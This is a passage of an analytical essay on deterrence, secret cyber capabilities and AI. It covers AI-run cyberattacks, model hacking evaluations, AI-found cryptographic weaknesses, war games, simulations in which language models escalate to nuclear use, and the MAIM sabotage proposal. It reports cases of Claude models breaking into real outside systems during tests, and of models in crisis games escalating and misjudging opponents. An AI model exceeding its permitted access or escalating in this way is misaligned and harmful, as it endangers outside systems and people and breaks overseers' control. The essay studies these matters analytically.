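Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that this is too simple for rivals in a long peacetime competition, who may want political benefits from their secret advantages before any war. They expect a state to be more willing to reveal a capability if it could develop a similar one, and if its rival might be unable to counter the capability even after learning of it. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological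 Diffusion Risks*, a published reply by Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), discusses the further risk that technology may spread to others.

Revealing a single software flaw is a poor way to threaten a rival, because the rival can usually fix it. Revealing an AI system that finds new flaws every week works better, because its owner could demonstrate one flaw, lose it, and still have a believable threat. But the rival would also learn from the demonstration that such a system is possible, which may be a reason to build one or to attack the project.

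Keeping the capability secret also has dangers. A rival that does not know it is vulnerable may stand firm in a crisis when it would otherwise have made concessions. A state can also hold a lead for years without gaining any influence from it, and then find that it can benefit only by using the capability.

### How often states have replied

Cyberattacks between rival states have been less common, and less likely to escalate, than many people expected. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, 2014) found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals engaged in cyber conflict from 2001 to 2011. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, 2019) examined 272 operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016. About a third drew a cyber response within a year. Most of these responses were minor, such as defacing a website or briefly knocking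 it offline.

The data are mainly useful for showing that small attacks have rarely led to larger ones, even when the victim had the means to retaliate. The low rate of reply does not mean that an attacker could expect to go unpunished after a serious attack. More than half of the 272 operations were espionage, which states generally tolerate. Some victims did not know who had attacked them, and others may have replied with sanctions or unreported secret operations.

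No known cyber operation has been decisive. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov found that cyberattacks had no discernible effect on the fighting in eastern Ukraine. The Viasat attack helped Russia for a short time at most. This is evidence against the idea that existing cyber weapons give the side that strikes first a large advantage.

Researchers can count only the cyber operations that someone has discovered and made public, so their datasets omit the most successful secret ones. They also omit the weapons that states are holding in reserve. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be saving its best weapons for a crisis. No two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war since cyber weapons appeared, so nobody has seen what they would use in one.

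### What AI has added

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the first well-documented case of a state using AI for most of an attack. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model against about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The group broke into only a small number of its targets, partly because some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining did not work.

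Models have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. In three of ten attempts, it also finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. But no defenders were watching the simulated network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The test therefore showed that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network, but provided little evidence of how it would perform against a well-defended one. Developers have released several stronger models since, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now.

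Officials have drawn different conclusions from such results. According to The Record, the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, cited testing in which Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, some of which people and automated tools had missed for more than two decades. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that AI was already helping adversaries find and exploit flaws at scale. But according to Fosse 107's *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, Horne also said that the new models were "not finding new attacks", only exposing more vulnerabilities. Finding many flaws at once could still matter strategically, because an attacker trying to disable a whole command network needs a way into every part of it.

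Real attacks are harder to interpret. In late November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected an attack and took its state pension portal and other services offline as a precaution, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI had enabled the attack (Gongora, *Digital security*), but the government has not explained how much difference AI made.

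Some AI intrusions have happened without anyone ordering them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a crisis between states, the victim of such an accident could easily mistake it for the start of an attack.

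### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* notes that the search for flaws is useful to software developers, but that malicious actors can use it to attack faster and on a larger scale. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that an important target has not patched. A study cited by Axelrod and Iliev found that about 30 per cent of disclosed flaws still had no patch after a month, even at large software companies.

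Defenders have one lasting advantage, because repairing a flaw removes it for good and forces attackers to find another. Skadden's podcast *Mythos, Glasswing and the View From the UK GCHQ* (2026), which features an official from Britain's signals intelligence agency, discusses the NCSC's expectation of a "forced correction", in which organisations finally fix security problems they have neglected for years. If that happens, software could end up safer than it was before AI. The danger is greatest until the correction is complete, and attackers who expect it have a reason to strike before then.

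Several companies have tried to shorten that period by giving defenders access first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and began Project Glasswing, which gave the model to large technology companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for vetted security workers.

A head start helps defenders only if it lasts longer than the repairs take. Suppose defenders get a model three months before attackers have an equally good one. If defenders find and repair a flaw in one month, and every user installs the repair within another, the flaw is fixed before attackers have their model. If a power company needs two years to replace old equipment, it remains exposed for 21 months after attackers get theirs. The programmes also do little against a state that already has a comparable model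 or steals one.

### Government control of releases

The US government has also controlled when companies may release their models. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos, in June 2026 and withdrew it days later because of concern about its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The model returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request.

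The system is officially voluntary. An executive order that June called for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out a licensing requirement. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

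These controls can keep a capability away from criminals and from states that would otherwise buy access to it, but they may not reassure a rival. The NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it could use early access to repair American systems or to attack Chinese ones. Chinese leaders cannot see which it is doing, and secrecy about the controls makes it harder for the United States to convince them that its aims are defensive.

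### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

Secure communication between strangers depends on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is extremely difficult. RSA, one of the main systems in use, relies on this problem, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different one. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so governments have been moving to "post-quantum" systems. The two main American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

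AI began to produce serious results in this field in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system that was not yet in use. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that experts had studied HAWK for more than two years, and that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher overseeing the work did not specialize in lattices.

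On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, two weeks after showing the results privately to several cryptographers. One describes a quantum attack that is faster than any previously known for extremely large keys. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. Panel member Vadim Lyubashevsky told ITPro (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough.

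The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) notes that the result still lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the kind of lattice the standards use, although the other three papers raised its confidence in lattices with less structure. The panel expects others to improve the attack. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum systems and to make sure they can quickly replace one system with another.

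A separate set of discoveries is more urgent. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. They had already told the US government, which referred to the discoveries in its December 2 warning. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings.

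Britain has confirmed part of this account. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters of a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use, but agreed with the Americans that the threat was not immediate. He added that 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum ones on December 3. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will also retire the older systems sooner but has given no new dates.

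Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret, which leaves everyone else to work from hints. One hint came from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. That warning is specific enough for defenders to act on, but it could also help attackers decide where to look.

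### If a state had found them first

The companies had good reason to disclose the weakness they found, since they depend on a secure internet and their own systems were vulnerable too. A foreign intelligence service could have quietly fixed its own government's systems and used the discovery against everyone else.

Axelrod and Iliev's model suggests that a state able to decrypt messages it has already intercepted should start immediately and read as much as it can, while hiding the source of its knowledge. Decrypting them leaves no trace on the target's computers, so the capability's stealth is nearly equal to its persistence, as in the table's third case. Britain did this with German messages in the Second World War and kept the achievement secret until the 1970s. Forging a digital signature, for example to pass off malicious code as a genuine software update, is easier to detect, so a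 state might save that for a war, when it could disrupt a rival's command network.

The victims would meanwhile have kept to their old timetables. Britain aims to move its most important services by 2031 and everything else by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. If a state had found a practical attack at the end of 2026, an organisation that moved in mid-2027 would have exposed about six months of new messages, and one that waited until 2035 at least eight years.

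The secret might not have lasted that long, since two companies separately found weaknesses within months. But a second discovery would end the secret only if the finder told the victims, and another intelligence service probably would not. Theft would not end the secret either. VandeHei reports that American officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption itself. The administration asked the companies to pause this research, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

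Disclosure has not removed every advantage of being first. The US government learned of the weaknesses months before the public did and could use them against foreign systems that are slow to change, though there is no public evidence that it has. If the attacks become practical, an adversary who has already copied messages will be able to read them, even if the sender has since moved to a new system.

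## War games, surveys and simulations

No public record shows what leaders would do if they had a secret way to disable a rival's nuclear forces, so researchers have put people in that position in war games. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports one of the first large studies of this kind, with 580 players in 115 teams.

### A secret way into the rival's nuclear command

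Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and declares the region its own. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and is considering using them first.

The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber "exploit" against the neighbour's nuclear command, which would probably work and would stop the neighbour launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Another group learned that the neighbour had one against them. A third group was in both positions, and a fourth was in neither. Comparing the groups separates the effect of having an exploit from the effect of being exposed to one.

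| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert (first crisis) | Used the exploit (second crisis) | Used nuclear weapons (second crisis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

None of the teams that were only vulnerable struck first, though Schelling's account of surprise attack might lead one to expect them to do so out of fear. In the first crisis, 60 per cent of their players said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so in the second. Some said this was because they doubted their weapons would work. That reason may not apply to other kinds of vulnerability. A state that expects its submarines to be found next week can still fire their missiles today, so it might feel more pressure to act.

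Only nine or ten teams, about 9 per cent, used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, and all of them had the exploit. If half the teams had an exploit and it made no difference, the chance that all the teams using nuclear weapons would have one is less than 1 in 500. The gap of about 12 percentage points in alert rates in the first crisis is much weaker evidence, because it could easily arise by chance with this many teams.

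The exploit also encouraged attacks by other means. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on a cyberattack, 19 combined one with other methods such as air strikes, and only four did not include one.

Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. But players with the exploit had been told that it would probably work, so using it was not necessarily a mistake. The teams without the exploit are better evidence of overconfidence, since a little over 30 per cent of them still included one in their plans for the second crisis.

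Some teams held the exploit safely, while others could suffer the same attack in return. In the first crisis, 45 per cent of the safe teams used it, compared with about half that share of the vulnerable teams. In the second crisis, the vulnerable teams used it slightly more often than the safe ones. The prospect of retaliation with the same attack seems to have restrained some teams while the stakes were moderate, but few once a nuclear attack seemed close. Some vulnerable teams said they had to use the exploit because the neighbour might use its own.

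Players were much more willing to launch a cyberattack on the nuclear command than to use nuclear weapons. Many saw the cyberattack as covert and less likely to escalate the crisis. One team impeached its own head of state for pushing to use the nuclear arsenal. If real leaders think the same way, the taboo on using nuclear weapons may do little to prevent a disarming strike that begins with a cyberattack.

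Several vulnerable teams tried to make their retaliation certain by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to machines. One team told its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons even to a successful cyberattack on the command network, and planned to tell the neighbour so. The plan has some logic as a deterrent, but under it a successful hack, or a fault that looked like one, would start a nuclear war.

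Teams wrote their plans without a live opponent and never learned whether the exploit worked or how the neighbour responded. This made the 115 results easy to compare, but it means the study shows how people choose their first move, not how a crisis would end. The players included officials, officers, academics and students. About 16 per cent had nuclear expertise, and no player faced real consequences for their decisions.

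### Games about the race for AGI

While the exploit game was about first use, RAND's Day After AGI exercises, which include the virus scenario described earlier, deal more with first acquisition. According to RAND's Girven, RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions of nine scenarios by late 2025, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The sessions totalled more than 1,400 player-hours, an average of about 13 players a session.

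Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants act as advisers to the American president. They first hear that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and wants government support.

Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but damage stability with China. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing.

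This fits the formal models, in which a larger prize for the winner makes racing more attractive. But RAND did not assign these beliefs at random. People who already favoured confronting China may have been quicker to accept that the advantage was real. An experiment could test whether the belief itself affects decisions by telling some groups that the lead would last and others that rivals would catch up within months.

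CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran a randomised experiment on a related question in early 2023. The players, who had at least ten years' experience in national security, faced a crisis with a rival great power and received different information about how far the rival had adopted AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. The two results are compatible, since a rival can use a great deal of AI without anyone thinking it decisive. A set of crisis games can also miss a modest effect.

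In another AI-race game, teams play governments and technology companies over several years of development. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". This is the preventive attack that Mueller and others fear. The finding comes from the developers' observations of many sessions, and players may assume the race is what matters because the game is about one.

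Beliefs like these can help cause a war even when they are wrong. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) compares the present with the years before 1914, when railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the defender but many people thought they favoured the attacker. That belief helped hurry governments into war.

### What the public says about retaliation

Survey experiments can test one feature of an attack at a time. Researchers give groups of respondents versions of a story that differ in one detail, then compare the groups' answers to measure that detail's effect. Schneider outlined such an experiment in slides published by NSI (2018). Its nine versions of an attack on an American power plant varied the means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the effects, such as economic damage or deaths.

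In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after an attack by other means, even when they thought the two equally serious. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a smaller experiment with similar results, using 800 people recruited through Amazon's online labour market. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent chose to escalate with offensive action. The sampling error on the last figure is under 3 points, but people recruited online may not be representative of the public.

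Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, took such findings to mean that American voters might press their leaders to keep a cyber conflict under control. An attacker could draw the less comforting conclusion that a victim will respond less strongly to a cyberattack than to other attacks that do the same damage.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, offer a different explanation. They argue that support for retaliation depends more on how covert an attack is than on its type or the damage it does. By covertness they mean how certain the victim is of the attacker's identity and how long it takes to find out. Cyberattacks would then draw weaker responses mainly because they are usually harder to trace. A cyberattack by an obvious attacker might anger people as much as a bombing, and more than sabotage by an unknown one.

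*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) measured the effect of doubt more directly, in an experiment in which 2,025 Americans chose between pairs of scenarios. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence agencies are 70 per cent certain that China carried out one attack and 40 per cent certain that Britain carried out another. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but the size of the effect depended on the respondent's political party and on the suspect, with allies given more benefit of the doubt than rivals. A third country that wanted to provoke a war could therefore do best by imitating an existing enemy of the target, because the public would accept that enemy's guilt on weaker evidence.

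Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario four times. People playing officials saw identifying the source of the attack as key to deciding how the government should respond.

A denial on its own may not create enough doubt to reduce support for retaliation. In an experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility for an explosion at a NATO base made no significant difference to American support for an air strike or war.

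Hedgecock and Sukin surveyed Americans about a real attack, the SolarWinds hack. In December 2020, investigators found that hackers had entered several federal agencies through SolarWinds software. The American government later linked the hackers to Russian intelligence. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that the public was highly sceptical of retaliation, although politicians in both parties called for it. But the hack was espionage, so the survey provides little evidence about how the public would respond to an attack that killed people or disabled an army.

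The public does not decide whether to retaliate. Its opinion could influence a president who spends weeks considering sanctions, but a president would have no time to consult it during a missile attack. Answers can also change with the method. When researchers tested whether small nuclear weapons made escalation more likely, a survey suggested that they did, but the effect was weaker in a war game with similar scenarios. Survey respondents do not debate their choices with colleagues or see how the enemy responds.

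### The desire for revenge

Surveys show people favoring restraint in response to cyberattacks. But after a physical attack that kills many people, leaders and the public may want to retaliate even if it gains them nothing. In *"Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It"* (2017), Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi argue that this desire makes the threat of nuclear retaliation credible. They argue that people evolved to want revenge because those known to take it were safer from attack, and that attackers can expect it because they are human too.

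In the earlier example, a state that had lost 60 in an attack would lose a further 40 by retaliating. If its leader valued revenge at 50, retaliating would be worth a net 10 to that leader, so the threat would be credible without a doomsday machine. If the leader valued revenge at only 30, retaliating would be a net loss of 10 and the threat would not be credible.

Laboratory games show that people will pay to punish. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Many people reject offers below about a fifth of the total, even from a stranger they will never meet again. But they give up only a few dollars, while a leader choosing nuclear retaliation might be giving up whatever remained of the country.

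A leader who wants revenge also has to act through a government. Advisers can argue, delay or refuse, like the players who impeached their head of state. But officers who have just lost their families might carry out an order they would question in peacetime. Nobody has been able to observe either response in practice.

Even if McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi are right about large and visible attacks, the desire for revenge is less of a deterrent to a decisive first use that is hard to trace or kills few people, such as secretly breaking a rival's codes. An attacker that understood this would choose a method that caused few deaths and left some doubt about who was responsible. The desire for revenge makes a threat of reprisal believable, but it can also make the reprisal larger than anyone had threatened.

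### Language models as leaders

Since 2024, researchers have also run simulated crises with language models in place of people. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, all now long out of date, play the leaders of eight fictional countries. All five escalated to some degree, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons.

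Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used later models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players represented nuclear-armed states and moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The choices ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

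| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against a copy of itself, so the 7 per cent for Gemini is one case and the 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 is two. In both GPT-5.2 cases, the accident rule had turned a lesser nuclear action into full-scale war.

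At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This figure counts games, not decisions, although AI Frontiers describes it as models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time. Games averaged about 31 decisions, and if each decision carried an independent 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 95 per cent of games would include it. Coincidentally, 9 per cent of human teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis of Schneider and colleagues' game, where each team made one plan. The 95 per cent and 9 per cent figures therefore cannot be compared directly. The calculation does not show that models and people are equally cautious, because decisions within a real game are not independent and the scenarios were different.

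Giving people and models the same crisis provides better evidence of a difference between them. Payne cites work by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who compared language models with national security experts in a scenario involving the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

Threats rarely worked in Payne's games. The opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear signal, threat or strike, and only 18 per cent of the time after nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing.

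GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. A side about to lose at a deadline is in a similar position to a state that expects its rival to acquire a decisive capability, because both expect waiting to end in defeat. Payne notes, though, that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

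The wording of the scenarios also matters for another of Payne's findings. Payne counts the models' references to closing windows of opportunity as strong support for the theory that shifts in power cause preventive war. But the scenario had told them that the opportunity might not come again, and one model repeated this in its reasoning. The fear of surprise attack did not affect the models uniformly. In a scenario about that fear, Gemini chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn of one game, while in another game Claude de-escalated, writing that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones.

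War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* praises the study's design but objects to commentators who took it as proof that AI in military decision systems will necessarily create new paths to escalation, and to others who drew an equally sweeping opposite conclusion. Payne accepts that the states were fictional and the victory conditions artificial. A model trained on decades of Cold War writing may also be reproducing what strategists wrote, which is often bolder than what leaders did.

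AI Frontiers makes the more basic objection that no political leader would hand the most important decision of a lifetime to a machine or follow its advice blindly, so we can learn little about the real danger from simulations of machines making that decision. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, which found none for nuclear decision-making.

This is a good reason not to treat Payne's rates as forecasts, but models could influence a decision without making it. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told ChinaTalk that the promise to keep humans in control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that AI will have to be used throughout the rest of the command system, including early warning. A leader might never ask a model whether to launch but still rely on one to predict what the enemy will do. In Payne's games, the models sometimes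 got these predictions badly wrong, noting signs of danger and then predicting restraint.

Some exercises now put people and models on opposite sides. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 game in which members of two congressional committees played the American government against an AI agent playing China's. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent can respond to what the players do, which the exploit game did not allow. But most of its training examples come from peacetime, when a state has reason to keep its best weapons hidden, so it may give players a poor idea of how China would open a war.

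## The proposal to deter by threat of sabotage

In the AI-race games, some teams that fell behind attacked the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, proposes a form of deterrence based on that impulse. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under the proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and so may decide not to try.

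### The premise and the ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's superintelligence project would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of the system. The rival could use a system it controlled to dominate everyone else, and a system it lost control of would itself be the danger. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure other states, because it would not bind a government that had become too strong to punish and would not prevent the rival from losing control by accident.

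The most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. At an ordinary pace, a state six months behind has six months of progress to make up. If the leader's AI does five years of research in those six months, the follower has five years of progress to make up.

The premise is about what rivals believe, so it could hold even if superintelligence would not bring dominance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that a decisive advantage would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which is technically very difficult. Foreign governments might still fear that the United States would use its lead to destroy them, and might consider a preventive war.

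MAIM's escalation ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage that degrades a training run, open cyberattacks on a project and finally physical attacks on data centres. A state would move up only if the milder steps failed.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this deterrence to be stable without further measures. They recommend that rivals explain their escalation ladders to each other and learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. Rivals should also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Finally, they should make their projects easier to inspect and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival could no longer stop them.

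The last condition is in tension with another part of the same strategy, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Security would have to stop criminals but still let in Chinese or American intelligence. That is possible, since states are much better at breaking in, but a model stolen by a foreign agency may spread beyond it.

### A forecast and a recommendation

The paper both predicts that states will sabotage threatening AI projects and recommends that they preserve their ability to do so. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear which of these Hendrycks and colleagues are defending. A commenter on the article, apparently one of the paper's writers, concedes that the paper could have been clearer.

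According to the comment, the forecast is based on the fact that states can now spy on and cripple projects that need huge data centres, and have a motive to do so if a rival is pulling far ahead. The recommendation is to keep projects vulnerable even if technology changes, for example if developers need less computing power or move underground.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that they expect it "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. The claim in TIME is easier to defend. States may already be able to sabotage each other's projects, but deterrence also requires the leader to expect sabotage and change its plans accordingly.

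The forecast could be right even if the recommendation is wrong. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the two separately in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which compares three outcomes: sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. Which outcome is best depends on how bad the war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the chance of making AI safe, and how much worse it would be to share the future with China than to have the United States dominate it.

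Suppose an American government assigns a value of 100 to a safe future that it dominates, 80 to one it shares with China, and zero to both nuclear war and the loss of control of AI. If the chance of making AI safe is 60 per cent in a race and 90 per cent after a slowdown, racing is worth 60 and the slowdown 72. MAIM would then be better than racing only if its risk of nuclear war was below about 17 per cent. If the slowdown raised the chance of safety only to 70 per cent, it would be worth 56, and this government would prefer to race even if MAIM carried no risk of war.

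### Acting before the capability exists

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, and MAIM threatens a response to research.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | An attack | A project that seems close to dominance |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
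| What has to survive | The victim's weapons | The ability to sabotage |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Both sides' societies | Both sides' AI projects |
| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify restraint |

MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, in the first section's terms, because it discourages a bid for dominance by making success unlikely, although it does this by attacking.

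Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides would permanently threaten to strike first. MAIM would also deliberately keep AI projects easy to destroy, and Schelling and Wohlstetter worried that weapons in that condition invited attack.

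The main published defence is *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, wrote it before Mazarr's essay but in answer to similar criticism. They accept that MAIM is "preemption", not retaliation, and say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. In their view, a saboteur does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who would carry it out. They write that the comparison with nuclear weapons was only a teaching aid and that the case for MAIM depends on features particular to AI.

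A good answer to the complaint that MAIM lacks a second-strike capability is that a state's AI project is not its means of retaliation, so losing a data centre would not leave it defenceless. But the state would still have its nuclear weapons, which could deter the saboteur.

The answer gives weaker support for the claim that preventive sabotage would be stable. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but those attacks delayed the programme for only a limited time, left inspectors knowing less about it, and were followed by a larger war.

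Deterrence theory could also support a policy nearly opposite to MAIM, in which threats would protect AI projects rather than endanger them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues in which rival AI powers coexist because each credibly threatens to retaliate for an attack on its essential AI infrastructure.

### What a rival can see

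A state can time its sabotage well only if it knows how close its rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that it often won't, for four reasons:

1. Chips, computing power and data centres are fairly visible, but better algorithms, architectures and uses of data are not. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones.
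2. A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it and leaders can decide what to do.
3. Development takes place in many laboratories, some with several sites.
4. Spying can cause a crisis of its own. Access that shows a state how far its rival has got may also let it steal the work and move ahead.

A laboratory that expects sabotage also has good reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it.

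Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is on the verge of dominance. Intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if it was, and 10 per cent of the time if it was not. When they raise the alarm, the chance that the danger is real is only about 32 per cent. Stricter standards might cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent but miss 40 per cent of real threats. The chance that the danger is real when the alarm is raised would then be about 76 per cent.

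Leaders might still act on the weaker evidence. Sabotage looks worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above 10 per cent, if domination would do a state 1,000 units of harm and sabotage would reliably prevent it at the expense of 100 units, including the risk of escalation. With a 32 per cent chance of danger, the state would attack, although about two in three such attacks would hit projects that posed no immediate threat.

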